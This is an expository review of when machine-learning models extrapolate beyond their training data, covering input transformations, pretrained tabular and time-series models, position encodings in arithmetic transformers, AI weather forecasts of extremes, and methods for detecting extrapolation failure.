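The complex models lost nearly all of their advantage on new clusters. The paper presents this as evidence that simple models can extrapolate about as well as complex ones while being easier to understand. It is weaker evidence that simple models extrapolate well, since both kinds were only slightly better than predicting a constant.

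The models in this comparison also differ in more than their number of inputs. The linear model fits a different kind of function from the others, and its single input can contain five of the original ones. The researchers also chose its formula using outcomes from a validation cluster that was not used for the other models. Because that cluster lay outside the training data, the selection favoured formulas that carry over to new groups, which ordinary cross-validation does not do.

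In most cases, adding the constructed input to the original inputs improved the models' extrapolation or left it unchanged. This result favours adding a good input over removing the others.

The linear model almost always predicted best on new clusters for two targets, the weight of fish and the heat capacity of organic molecules. The inputs for the molecules were computed properties such as rotational constants and the energies of electron orbitals. One of the best formulas for heat capacity combined three of them, including the energy of a molecule's vibrations at absolute zero. That makes physical sense, since molecules store heat partly by vibrating. The study did not test whether models extrapolate better from such quantities than from descriptions of a molecule's structure, such as its bonds. It does note that modellers often can't obtain structural inputs for large sets of candidate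 materials.

The formula for fish is harder to justify. It multiplies the square of one length by the logarithm of the width and the square root of a ratio of height to length. Its squared correlation with weight was 0.98, but Muckley and colleagues did not require formulas to respect units. The logarithm of the width changes depending on whether the width is in centimetres or inches. For fish of the same shape and density, weight grows with the cube of length. The formula grows more slowly than that when the fish are large, so it would underestimate the weight of large enough fish.

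### Species in new places and times

Ecologists face the same choice when they move a species distribution model to another region or period. A good score in the original setting is a poor guide to performance in the new one. In *Effects of species traits and environmental predictors on performance and transferability*, the models' average area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.923 in cross-validation, 0.615 on independent data from another period, and 0.601 on data from another period and place. Three sets of predictors, one of them climatic, described the species' distributions about equally well.

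Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, tested the common rule of dropping inputs that are strongly correlated with others. They modelled 22 North American carnivores and 9 Australian marsupials with Maxent, a widely used program that penalises complexity much as the lasso does. They picked small subsets of 19 climate variables at random, either without restriction or with no two variables correlated above 0.7. They then tested the models on sites scattered among the training sites and on sites in a separate block of territory.

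Excluding correlated predictors made no significant difference to performance. Models did significantly worse when the correlations among predictors changed between the training and test regions, and when the test region had unfamiliar climates. These results fit the earlier example of a driver and its proxy. A correlation threshold applied to the training region can't account for how much the correlations will change elsewhere. The experiment did not test the number of predictors separately.

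Other studies disagree about how much the choice of predictors matters. For an invasive seaweed, *Improving Transferability of Introduced Species' Distribution Models* reports that choosing appropriate predictors markedly improved transfer between regions. Model complexity and the choice of background area, where conditions are sampled for comparison with the species' known sites, had relatively minor effects. For six species of mosquito, *Changes in the recent habitat suitability of Euro-Mediterranean Anopheles species* found that background selection influenced transferability more than the selection of predictors within a model did. Neither study covers enough species to support a general rule. A much larger comparison, of 1,158 species, examined how predictors combine and found that including interactions between them did not consistently improve transferability (*Interaction Effects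 Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*).

Many ecologists reduce the number of inputs by combining predictors instead of dropping them. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals*, for example, uses models with four principal components in place of 19 climate variables, partly to make the models more transferable. Principal components are weighted sums of the original variables, chosen to preserve as much of their variation as possible, and these four preserve over 90% of it.

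The discarded variation may matter in a new climate. In the earlier example, the inputs a and b were equal throughout training and only b drove the target. Their first principal component is proportional to a + b, and it contains all the variation in the training data. A regression on this component predicts (a + b)/2, the same equal split as before, so it makes the same error when a and b differ. The model no longer has two correlated inputs, but its accuracy still depends on a and b staying equal. It also no longer receives the difference a − b, which would have shown that they had separated.

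## Do pretrained models and learned features remove the choice?

Aguilar and colleagues argue that the choice of inputs still determines how well a model predicts beyond its training range, even when a deep network builds its own features from raw inputs or has been pretrained on many other datasets. They accept that on familiar data, learned features beat inputs selected, combined or transformed by hand, if there are enough examples and not too much noise. Pretraining, they argue, only makes the effect of the input choice harder to see. Their experiments mostly support this. The best contrary evidence comes from weather forecasting, where global training data make many local records less novel than they seem.

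### Frozen models on familiar test problems

TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables, and TimesFM, a pretrained model for time series, can make predictions for a new task without changing their weights. The user gives TabPFN a table of labelled examples, or gives TimesFM the past values of a series. Since the user doesn't need to train the model, the form of the data is one of the few things left to choose.

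Aguilar and colleagues gave both models the sine wave and the power law y = x² from their earlier experiments. The table shows errors beyond the training range. The matching transformation is the sine and cosine of x for the wave, and logarithms of both x and y for the power law.

| Task | Model | Untransformed | Matching transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| Sine wave | TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |
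| Power law | TabPFN | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| Power law | TimesFM | 77.7% | 28.3% |

TabPFN's error on the raw sine task was 0.2% inside the training range. Outside it, predictions were off by about 1.4 on average, more than the height of the wave. A flat line at the top of the wave would have had a lower error, 157%. With sine and cosine columns, the new points have the same inputs as points in the training range, so TabPFN only has to interpolate.

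Logarithms do not have this effect. In log x, the training points run from 0 to 0.69 and the test points from 0.69 to 2.30. The test region extends 2.3 training widths past the edge of the training data, compared with eight in raw x, but every test point is still beyond every training point. According to Aguilar and colleagues, TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes, and the largest outcome here is near 4. Linear regression on the same logarithms had an error of only 3.2%.

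TimesFM did much better than TabPFN on the untransformed wave. It receives a sequence of values, and its pretraining seems to bias it towards continuing the sequence as a repeating pattern. This bias is useful, and the user did not have to supply it, but it is still an assumption. Given data from the Taylor polynomial that imitates the sine, TimesFM again forecast a wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that produced the data.

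The user can also change the assumption while leaving the weights fixed. On data from y = x², TimesFM's forecast of log y had an error of 28.3% when the accompanying column was log x. When that column was x, the error exceeded 9,999%, and the forecast was far closer to the alternative exponential curve than to x².

In the planet data, the in-range error is a poor guide to how well the model extrapolates. The next table gives TabPFN's errors when it predicted orbital periods from the planet's distance and the star's mass.

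| Inputs | Error on nearby planets | Error on distant planets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, mass | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| Log distance, mass | 4.4% | 20.8% |
| Log distance, log mass | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| Distance, log mass | 4.4% | 7,188.4% |

All four versions look equally good on nearby planets. On distant ones, even the best version's error is more than five times the 3.8% error of linear regression with both logarithms. The physically correct form is not the best of the four for TabPFN. The last row also shows that TabPFN can predict values outside the range of the training outcomes. Distant planets have longer periods than nearly all the nearby ones, and an error of several thousand per cent requires predicted periods that are far too long.

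### What carries over from one table to another

Pretrained table models transfer well to new subjects. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) pretrained a separate model on each of 88 real tables and tested every model on 107 others. A model pretrained only on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels laid out as columns, predicted Californian house prices well. Another, pretrained on a single table about colleges, nearly matched random forests across the test tables.

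Pretraining on a table with the same subject as the test table brought no visible advantage, and tables that were good for one test task tended to be good for the rest. The number of columns was the best predictor of success, while the number of rows had almost no predictive value. Pretraining repeatedly picks one column as the target and some of the others as inputs, so ten columns allow about 5,000 tasks and twenty allow about 10 million. When pretraining used the same table but only five tasks, the resulting models did little better than chance.

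Shaheen and colleagues propose that these models work mainly by retrieval, finding labelled examples similar to each new row and combining their outcomes. In support, they report that models better at locating points within their own examples also predicted better. Forcing the architecture to behave more like a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar examples, had little effect on performance.

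If this is right, a model can move from digits to house prices without extrapolating in the sense used here. It carries over a way of using similar rows, and the house-price examples supply the relation between the columns. Benchmarks of this kind draw the examples and the new rows from the same table, so similar rows are usually available. Retrieval would also explain why TabPFN succeeded once it had sine and cosine columns, since those columns place each new point near examples with the right outcome. But retrieval can't fully explain TabPFN's behavior, because an average of nearby planets' periods could not have overshot so badly.

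People who build pretrained models also have to choose columns. Shaheen and colleagues pretrained on 1,732 tables and measured an average R² of 0.815 on regression tasks. This rose to 0.828 when they thinned out columns correlated above 0.90 and skipped tables left with fewer than five inputs. Discarding every table with fewer than 30 columns lowered it to 0.789. The gain from cleaning is small, and the tests involved no deliberate shift, so the results don't show that removing correlated columns helps extrapolation.

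### Position as an input

Language models receive text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer's attention mechanism compares tokens without regard to their order, so designers usually add a position encoding, which is a set of numbers that describes each token's position. This encoding is an input feature, like a pendulum's length, and texts longer than those in the training data take it outside its training range.

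One common position encoding learns a separate set of numbers for each position, so training never adjusts the numbers for positions absent from the training data. The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding instead gives position t the values sin(t/s) and cos(t/s) for a fixed series of scales s. These values are defined at every position, but the network may still respond incorrectly at positions it was not trained on.

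Aguilar and colleagues tested this with sequences whose correct labels repeat with period P. The label at position t is f(t mod P), where f randomly assigns one of 256 labels to each position in the period. The tokens are random, so only the position helps predict the label. The models were trained on four periods and tested on the next two. Besides a transformer, the researchers tested Mamba and S4D, which pass a hidden state along the sequence. The table gives the range of average errors beyond the training positions for periods of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Guessing gives an error of 99.6%.

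| Position encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine with exact period P | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard sinusoidal | 98.4–99.3% | 98.3–99.0% | 97.9–99.4% |
| Learned separately for each position | 97.7–99.4% | 96.4–99.5% | 98.4–99.4% |
| Four learned frequencies | 32.9–66.7% | 66.3–99.6% | 7.4–59.6% |
| None | 98.4–99.5% | 97.9–99.1% | 22.1–82.7% |

The standard sinusoidal encoding had an error of 0.0% within the training positions. A network can achieve this by memorising a label for each position, and the encoding does not mark positions one period apart as equivalent. When an encoding uses the exact period, those positions have identical encodings. The benefit lasted for at least 4,096 further positions when P was 128.

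Longer training sequences helped in some cases. A transformer with rotary encoding, which represents the distance between tokens by rotating their internal vectors, had an error of 90.3% when P was 64 and training covered four periods. The error fell to 45.6% with 32 periods. The extra repetitions evidently helped the network learn the pattern, but not reliably.

The encoding with four learned frequencies is the most direct test of learned features, because training could in principle find the exact period. In the transformer with P = 64, the average error over three runs was 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is consistent with one perfect run and two complete failures. Every run had 0.0% error within the training positions, so the successful run could not have been identified from that error.

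The architecture can sometimes supply the structure without an encoding. With P = 512 and a hidden state of size 16, S4D made no errors without an encoding, inside or beyond the training positions. With state sizes of 64 and 256, it failed in both regions. The experiment demonstrates the principle more than it provides a practical method, because the researchers built the period into the successful encoding and ordinary language has no single period.

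### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a more natural test of position, and researchers studied it intensively in 2023 and 2024. They trained small transformers on sums of short numbers and tested them on longer ones. The rule for addition is the same at every length, but longer numbers have digits in positions that did not occur in training.

A model that writes the answer to 5832 + 4169 in the usual order, 10001, has to start with the digit that depends on carries from all the columns to its right. If the model writes the answer backwards, it starts with 2 + 9, writes 1 and carries 1. Each later digit then needs only two digits and the previous carry. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) explains this reversed format and index hints, which label matching digits with the same letter. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, so the model can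 find the digits to add by their letters instead of by counting positions.

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) collected results from several earlier experiments.

| Format and position encoding | Digits in training | Digits reached in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits, absolute positions | 7 | 7 |
| Reversed digits, no encoding | 8 | 9 |
| Reversed digits with random spaces, no encoding | 10 | 11 |
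| Index hints, no encoding | 30 | 45 |
| Reversed digits, index hints, randomised positions | 40 | 100 |

The experiments differ in other ways too, so the table is only a rough comparison. The random spaces stop a model from tying a digit's role to its absolute position. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) attributes failures on longer numbers to this dependence on position. Randomised positions address the range problem directly. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that longer sequences otherwise contain position numbers that never occurred in training.

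*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) separated the effects of index hints and digit order. With hints, models could add longer numbers in either the usual or the reversed digit order, as long as the carries were easy. When a carry had to pass through more digits than in any training example, models still did well with the reversed order but failed completely with the usual one. Hints let the model find the right digits, but only reversal turns a long chain of carries into a series of short, familiar steps. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' graph networks succeeded on shortest paths because the architecture left only a simple sum to learn at each step.

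A better position encoding can provide much of the same benefit. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) started from the hypothesis that models lose track of each digit's position in its number. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) cites a result in which models trained on 20-digit numbers reached about 99% accuracy on numbers of up to 100 digits when each digit's position was encoded relative to the start of its number.

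Encodings that help with one operation may not help with another. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that relative position encodings let models trained on 5-digit addition handle 15-digit addition, but failed for multiplication. Adding 10 to 50 examples from the longer range to the training set let models trained on 5-digit by 3-digit products handle 35-digit by 3-digit ones.

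All of these were small models trained from scratch, so the results show how number format affects learning under controlled conditions. They are weak evidence about arithmetic in current large language models, which can write out intermediate steps or run a program.

### Genes in unfamiliar species

In one example from biology, the useful features come from knowledge that holds across species. Cells read the coding parts of DNA three bases at a time, and each triplet, or codon, stands for an amino acid or for "stop". Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers to tell coding from non-coding 300-base stretches of baker's yeast DNA, then tested them on five other organisms without further training.

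Two versions used only generic position encodings, one learned and one sinusoidal. A third added a position signal that repeats every three bases and measured how strongly the network's internal signals repeated with the same period. The fourth also received counts of stop codons and the frequencies of amino acids, calculated from the DNA sequence. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. GC content, the share of a genome's bases that are guanine or cytosine, varies widely between species.

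| Organism | GC content | Learned positions | Sinusoidal | Period of three | All genetic-code features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (training species) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.903 | 0.962 |
| Fission yeast | 36% | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.917 | 0.953 |
| *B. subtilis* | 44% | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli* | 50% | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| Malaria parasite | 19% | 0.606 | 0.483 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
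| Tuberculosis bacterium | 65% | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.718 | 0.750 |

The generic versions worked well on fission yeast, whose GC content is close to that of the training species, and did worse as the difference in GC content grew. On the tuberculosis bacterium, both ranked non-coding stretches above coding ones more often than not. This suggests that they relied on a cue whose relationship to coding was reversed in that genome, and base composition is an obvious candidate. The sinusoidal version also averaged slightly below chance on the malaria parasite, but its results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

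The genetic-code features transferred to every organism, though not equally well. Stop codons may be part of the reason. Three of the 64 possible triplets are stops, so random DNA with equal shares of the four bases contains about 4.7 per 100 triplets. A coding stretch contains almost none in the frame the cell reads, so a low count is evidence of coding. All three stop codons (TAA, TAG and TGA) are rich in adenine and thymine, so they become rarer as GC content rises. Random DNA would contain about 10 per 100 triplets at 19% GC, but only about 2.5 at 65%, the level in the tuberculosis bacterium. Their absence is therefore weaker evidence in that organism. This can't be the whole explanation, because the period-of-three version doesn't count stop codons and was also weakest there.

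The experiment isolates extrapolation less cleanly than the sine wave does. The genetic-code features were already much better on yeast itself, so an ordinary held-out test would have been enough to select them. The generic models were also small and trained on only 10,000 stretches of DNA. A large model pretrained on thousands of genomes might learn the period of three on its own, and its training data would include genomes with many different GC contents. The experiment shows that the features help when data are limited to one species, but not how much of that benefit broad pretraining could provide without them.

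### Weather records and the reach of global data

AI weather models are the strongest test of what broad data can do. They learn from decades of global weather and take basic quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure as inputs. Several studies have found that they predict extremes, particularly record-breaking ones, less well than physics-based models do.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this criticism rests on an unfair comparison. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or a record 42 °C, a model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 39 °C, and never the record. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict the record. The fair comparison is between ensembles, whose many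 forecasts give a probability for each outcome.

The researchers compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. They used temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a value as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. For forecasts made three days ahead, the squared error of the forecast probabilities for records was 24% lower for FGN than for the physics ensemble, and 21% lower for GenCast. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast.

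A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's missed records to 9–16%, so part of the AI models' advantage came from the raw ensemble's forecasts being too cool and too narrowly spread. The corrected ensemble still had less accurate probabilities than the AI models, with an improvement of only 14%. The evidence that AI models handle these records well is therefore good, but it comes from a single year.

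However, a record for one place need not be extreme for the model. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London in July 2022, but it is ordinary in many hotter places and appears thousands of times in global training data. Global data can therefore bring a local extreme inside the training range, as a good transformation can, without a hand-made feature. Some of the 2022 records may not have been new locally either, since the baseline ended in 2017. The forecasts also start from measurements made a few days earlier, when a heatwave may already be developing. Success at this task does not show that the same models could project a climate several degrees warmer.

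Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed, with AI models forecasting tracks well but underestimating peak winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For the 2025 storms with enough usable forecasts, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%. But both models predicted peak winds that were too weak for much of the forecast period, whereas the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference values on average. *WP-MIP* (2026), the plan for a large comparison of weather models, also describes skilful track forecasts with winds that are too weak.

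The pretraining data offer a likely explanation. Both models learned first from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and then from more recent analyses with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after this second stage. However, the models reproduced the relation between wind and central pressure in the newer data once the researchers removed differences in the overall levels of each. The models seem to have learned useful physical structure from pretraining, along with ERA5's errors.

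None of these storms was necessarily stronger than every storm in the training data. To test how a model handles storms stronger than any it was trained on, researchers have to remove the most extreme ones before training. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study that did this for tropical cyclones. The AI weather model trained without the strongest storms could not forecast Category 5 cyclones, the most intense class, and the study concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker ones. A model can learn from hot days in other countries to forecast a record in London, but this model had no examples of the strongest cyclones from any region.

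## How can extrapolation failure be detected before a model is used?

Modellers can often detect extrapolation failure as in the cyclone study, by withholding the most extreme cases, fitting the model to the rest and testing it on the withheld ones. They can also measure how far new cases are from the training data, or test the model in a simulated future. A model that passes all these checks may still fail, because each check covers only the changes present in its own data.

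### Why random cross-validation misleads

In five-fold cross-validation with 1,000 cases, each model trains on a random 800 and predicts the other 200. For any given input, a held-out value has a 2/801 chance, or about one in 400, of lying outside the range of those 800, and when it does, it is usually only just outside. Cross-validation therefore measures interpolation almost exclusively. The test is even easier when the data come from neighbouring days or places, because a held-out day often has nearly the same weather as the days before and after it.

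The earlier task of predicting y = x² at x = 10 from points between 1 and 2 shows how this can mislead. The table compares random cross-validation with a test that fits each model to the points below 1.8 and predicts the rest. The first two columns of numbers are root-mean-square errors. These errors are calculated by assuming that the tree has many small boxes and that the ReLU network fits the curve closely, then continues at the same slope beyond the training points.

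| Model | Random cross-validation | Points above 1.8 held out | Error at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | near 0 | 0.43 | 96 |
| Linear regression on x | 0.07 | 0.21 | 72 |
| ReLU network | near 0 | 0.02 | 64 |
| Linear regression of log y on log x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree scores better than the straight line in random cross-validation, although the line is more accurate at x = 10. Holding out the edge of the data ranks all four models correctly. But the network's error of 0.02 on that edge gives very little indication that its error will reach 64 further out.

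### Holding out edges, clusters and regions

*Extrapolation validation (EV)* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes some earlier schemes from chemistry and materials science for choosing which cases to withhold. Meredig and colleagues group similar cases into clusters and withhold one cluster at a time. Xiong and colleagues sort the cases by their target values and predict the next block from the blocks before it. A third scheme trains on data from before a certain date and tests on later data. This comes closest to how chemists use a model to make discoveries, but many datasets have no suitable dates.

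Withholding clusters of data from training can considerably change how well a model appears to perform, as it did for the complex models that Muckley and colleagues tested. However, a withheld cluster may lie between two others, in which case the model only has to interpolate.

Sorting by the target can make a good model look bad. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a signal that the inputs determine and noise of equal variance. The cases with the highest outcomes tend to have both a high signal and positive noise. A model that had learned the true relation would predict only half of their excess over the mean, so it would seem to underestimate extremes. Sorting by an input avoids this problem.

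Splits by hospital, region or period have a different advantage. They do not depend on the inputs, so they can expose a model that relies on some unrecorded factor staying the same across groups. The tumour classifier described earlier, for instance, did much worse at a withheld hospital than at its training hospitals. However, such splits can only reveal differences that already exist among the groups in the data.

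### Extrapolation validation

Yu and colleagues turned the idea of withholding the edge into a systematic procedure for data with many inputs:

1. Sort the training cases by one input, from smallest to largest.
2. Refit the model to the first 80% and calculate its root-mean-square error on the last 20%.
3. Repeat this for every other input, and for the leverage, a measure of how unusual a case is when all its inputs are taken together.
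4. Repeat everything with the order reversed, so that the smallest values are withheld.

For methods that involve randomness, such as random forests, they refit the model 100 times and average the predictions.

The study applied the procedure to 11 learning methods that predicted the temperature at which polyimides, a family of heat-resistant plastics, soften. The data covered 1,321 measurements, and each model used the same 29 numerical features describing the molecules. Ordering the data by each feature and by leverage, in both directions, gave 60 tests per method. The average error was around 20 °C, close to the measurement error, for a neural network, a Gaussian process and three kinds of linear regression. It was around 40 °C for random forests, three kinds of boosted trees and k-nearest neighbours.

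Yu and colleagues group k-nearest neighbours with the methods that involve trees, although it builds no tree. It predicts the average outcome of similar training cases, so it has the same upper limit as a forest. They trained all 11 methods on artificial data with x between 400 and 1,000, then tested them on x from 20 to 1,400. The same five methods gave constant predictions outside the training range, and tuning their settings did not help.

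The paper's broader conclusion that methods without trees extrapolate well is too strong, because its artificial targets were straight lines or fairly gentle curves, and neural networks fail on more strongly curved ones. The artificial tests with several inputs were also easier than they appear, since all five inputs were functions of the same x and so always changed together.

A low error on the withheld fifth means little if those cases are barely outside the range of the rest. Yu and colleagues therefore report an extrapolation degree. For each input, they take the withheld values that fall outside the remaining range and calculate

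(total distance beyond the edge) / (total distance from the training mean)

and they average this ratio over all inputs. Suppose the remaining values of an input have a mean of 5 and a maximum of 8, and the withheld values are 9 and 12. The distances beyond the edge are 1 and 4, and the distances from the mean are 4 and 7, so the ratio is 5/11, or 0.45. If a second input stays within its range and so contributes zero, the extrapolation degree is about 0.23.

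Comparing a model's error with how far each input lies outside its training range can show which inputs the model handles badly. One of the 11 methods, a support vector machine, had large errors when three of the descriptors fell only slightly below their training range. The researchers advise against using it for molecules with lower values of those three. Its error stayed small when another descriptor rose well above its range. A modeller could use such results to decide which input to transform first.

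Sorting the data by one input does not separate its effect from the effects of correlated inputs. In the river-flow data, withholding the warmest days would also withhold many of the sunniest ones, so a network that confuses the effects of temperature and sunlight could still pass the test. Data also cannot be sorted by an input that never varied, such as gravity in pendulum timings from Earth.

### Choosing inputs just beyond the boundary

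Aguilar and colleagues chose among feature maps by testing them on data withheld from the edge of the available range. The data came from a sine wave with slight noise. They compared four linear regressions, whose inputs were sine and cosine, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, or x alone, and trained each on 200 points between −π and 0. Cross-validation on these points selected the sine and cosine inputs in 81.3% of 300 trials and a set of powers in the rest. Scoring the models on 100 points between 0 and π, just outside the training range, selected the sine and cosine inputs every time. The difference persisted across noise levels from 0.001 to 1.

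The reason is that the candidates separate once they leave the data to which they were all fitted. Suppose two known functions differ by Δ on average (in the root-mean-square sense) over a strip outside the training range, and the strip contains m measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. The best test between them picks the right one with probability

Φ(t/2), where t = √m · Δ/σ

This has the same form as the bound on tests inside the training range, but Δ is no longer small. If the two functions agree at the boundary and their difference then grows by 1 per unit of x, Δ is the width of the strip divided by √3. With 100 measurements, noise of 0.1 and a strip 0.1 wide, t is 5.8 and the test is right 99.8% of the time. If the strip is 0.01 wide, the test is right about 61% of the time.

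Using a thin strip can therefore be worse than using none. The strip in the main experiment was as wide as the training range. When Aguilar and colleagues narrowed it to 0.02, or 0.6% of that range, the method chose correctly only 57% to 69% of the time. At a width of 0.04, it chose correctly at most 72% of the time, still less often than cross-validation. They estimate that t must be about 6 for reliable selection.

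Near-boundary validation achieved its perfect score partly because it used 100 measurements that cross-validation did not have, and because the correct inputs were among only four candidates. A modeller with no data beyond the training range can withhold a strip at the edge of that range, as in extrapolation validation, and then refit the chosen model to all the data. This requires only extra computation, but it tests how the candidates behave beyond the reduced range, not beyond the full one.

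Aguilar and colleagues also propose a quicker check for long lists of candidate inputs. For each candidate, they fit a sparse polynomial regression and measure its error outside the training range. They tried this on 35 combinations of functions and inputs. Relative to the variation in the target, the error was at most 0.00004 for the combinations they had labelled correct in advance and at least 0.096 for those labelled wrong.

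The check fails when no polynomial in any of the candidate inputs can reproduce the function. For tanh(5 sin x · cos 2x), the remaining error ranged from 0.19 to 1.0, so the check showed that none of the candidates fitted but could not identify the right inputs. The check also requires outcomes, or their rates of change, from outside the training range. Since the full models can be tested directly on the same data, the check is mainly useful for shortening the list of candidate inputs.

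### Measuring distance from the training data

When no outcomes from the new conditions exist, a modeller can still compare the new inputs with the old ones. Chemists often use leverage for this. If X is the table of training inputs, with one row per case, and x is the row for a new case, its leverage is

h = x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ

In a linear regression with noise of variance σ², the noise causes a variance of hσ² in the prediction for a case with leverage h. A common rule is to flag any case whose leverage is more than three times the training average.

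Leverage can detect new combinations of familiar values. For example, a regression might have a constant term and two standardised inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs across 100 training cases. The average leverage is then 0.03, and the limit, three times the average, is 0.09. A case two standard deviations above the mean in both inputs has a leverage of 0.05. If one input is instead two standard deviations below the mean, the leverage is 0.81, far over the limit, although neither value is unusual by itself.

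But leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, so it does not detect gaps in the middle. It also does not depend on the outcomes. A straight line fitted to y = x² between 1 and 2 is wrong by about 72 at x = 10, yet its leverage there is the same as it would be if the data were truly linear and the prediction correct.

Ecologists often map a score called the multivariate environmental similarity surface, which Elith, Kearney and Phillips introduced in 2010. It scores each variable at a new site separately. If the value is above the training maximum, the score is

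100 × (maximum − value) / (maximum − minimum)

and a similar formula applies below the minimum. With training temperatures from 5 to 25 °C, a site at 27 °C scores −10. Inside the range, the score is twice the percentage of training sites beyond the value on the nearer side, so the median scores 100. The site's overall score is the lowest among its variables, and a negative score means that at least one variable is outside its range. Like any check of one variable at a time, it misses new combinations. Both cases in the leverage example would get about the same low but positive score.

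Meyer and Pebesma proposed the area of applicability in 2021 for models that predict maps from scattered measurements. They standardise each input and multiply it by its importance in the fitted model, so that differences in irrelevant inputs count for little. The dissimilarity index of a new case is then

DI = (distance to the nearest training case) / (average distance between training cases)

For example, suppose one input has an importance of 3 and another has an importance of 1. A new case differs from its nearest training case by 0.5 standard deviations in the first input and 2 in the second. The weighted differences are 1.5 and 2, so the weighted distance is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If the average weighted distance between training cases is 4, the index is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

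To set the limit by cross-validation, the modeller calculates the index for every training case using only cases from other folds, then takes the largest value, excluding outliers. If the limit is 0.4, a new case with a higher index is outside the area of applicability. Inside the area, the cross-validation error should be a fair guide to accuracy. The limit depends on how the modeller formed the folds. Withholding whole regions, for instance, usually gives a larger area and a larger expected error.

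### Changes that distance measures miss

Leverage, similarity and dissimilarity are calculated only from the model's inputs, so they can miss a change in a variable that was left out. Suppose the target is x + z, the model receives only x, and z averages 0 in training but 3 in the new conditions. If x is distributed as before, all three measures stay the same, but the predictions are too low by about 3 on average. The pendulum model that received length but not gravity failed on the Moon in this way.

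A dissimilarity index can miss a change in an input even when that input is recorded. An input that was constant in training has no importance in the fitted model and a standard deviation of zero, so most software would drop it before calculating the index. The area of applicability of a model trained on Earth could then include the Moon, even if gravity were among the recorded inputs. Checking each variable's range would reveal the difference in gravity. Weighting inputs by importance reduces false alarms about those that never matter, but it assumes that the inputs that mattered in training are the ones that will matter later.

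A point's distance from the training data also depends on the form of the inputs. With sine and cosine inputs, points in the next period are close to the training data whether the true function is the sine or the polynomial that approximates it. A distance calculated from transformed inputs therefore cannot test the assumption behind the transformation.

### Testing against a simulated future

Climate researchers have no observations from 2090 to test a downscaling model against, but they can use simulations instead. In a pseudo-reality test, they treat the output of a regional climate model as if it were real observations. A regional climate model takes the output of a coarse global model at the boundaries of a smaller area and calculates the weather inside that area in more detail. The researchers train the downscaling model on the simulated past and then compare its projections with the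 simulated future.

González-Abad and Baño-Medina (2023), in *Deep Ensembles to Improve Uncertainty Quantification of Statistical Downscaling Models*, ran such a test for temperature in western North America. Their network's inputs were air temperature, specific humidity and the height of pressure levels, each at four levels of a global model's atmosphere. They trained it on 1980–2002 and tested how well it reproduced the regional model's near-surface temperatures until 2100. For each place and day, the network predicted a mean and a standard deviation, which define a range that should contain the simulated temperature 95% of the time.

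At one location in 2100, the network did well in February but was too cool in summer. In August, its 95% range did not include the simulated temperatures. Across the whole region, summer errors were larger for periods further from the training years. Tests on the historical climate could not have shown this, because that climate had no days like the hottest future ones.

The researchers then trained ten copies of the network from different random starting points, a method called a deep ensemble. If copy i predicts the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the combined variance is

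average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

Suppose three copies of a model predict 30, 32 and 34 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The combined mean is 32 °C. The combined variance is 1 + 2.67, where the 1 is each copy's own variance and the 2.67 is the variance of the three predictions, so the standard deviation is 1.9 °C. The 95% range widens from about ±2 °C to ±3.8 °C because the copies' predictions differ.

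The ensemble helped more for later periods. It hardly changed the average summer error in 2006–2040 but reduced it by about 0.1 °C in 2071–2100. The share of summer temperatures within the 95% range improved by an average of 4% in the first period and 11% in the last. Three or four copies gave most of the reduction in error, and five or six gave most of the improvement in the ranges. A wider range captures more values almost automatically, so the lower error is better evidence that the ensemble helped, although the effect is small.

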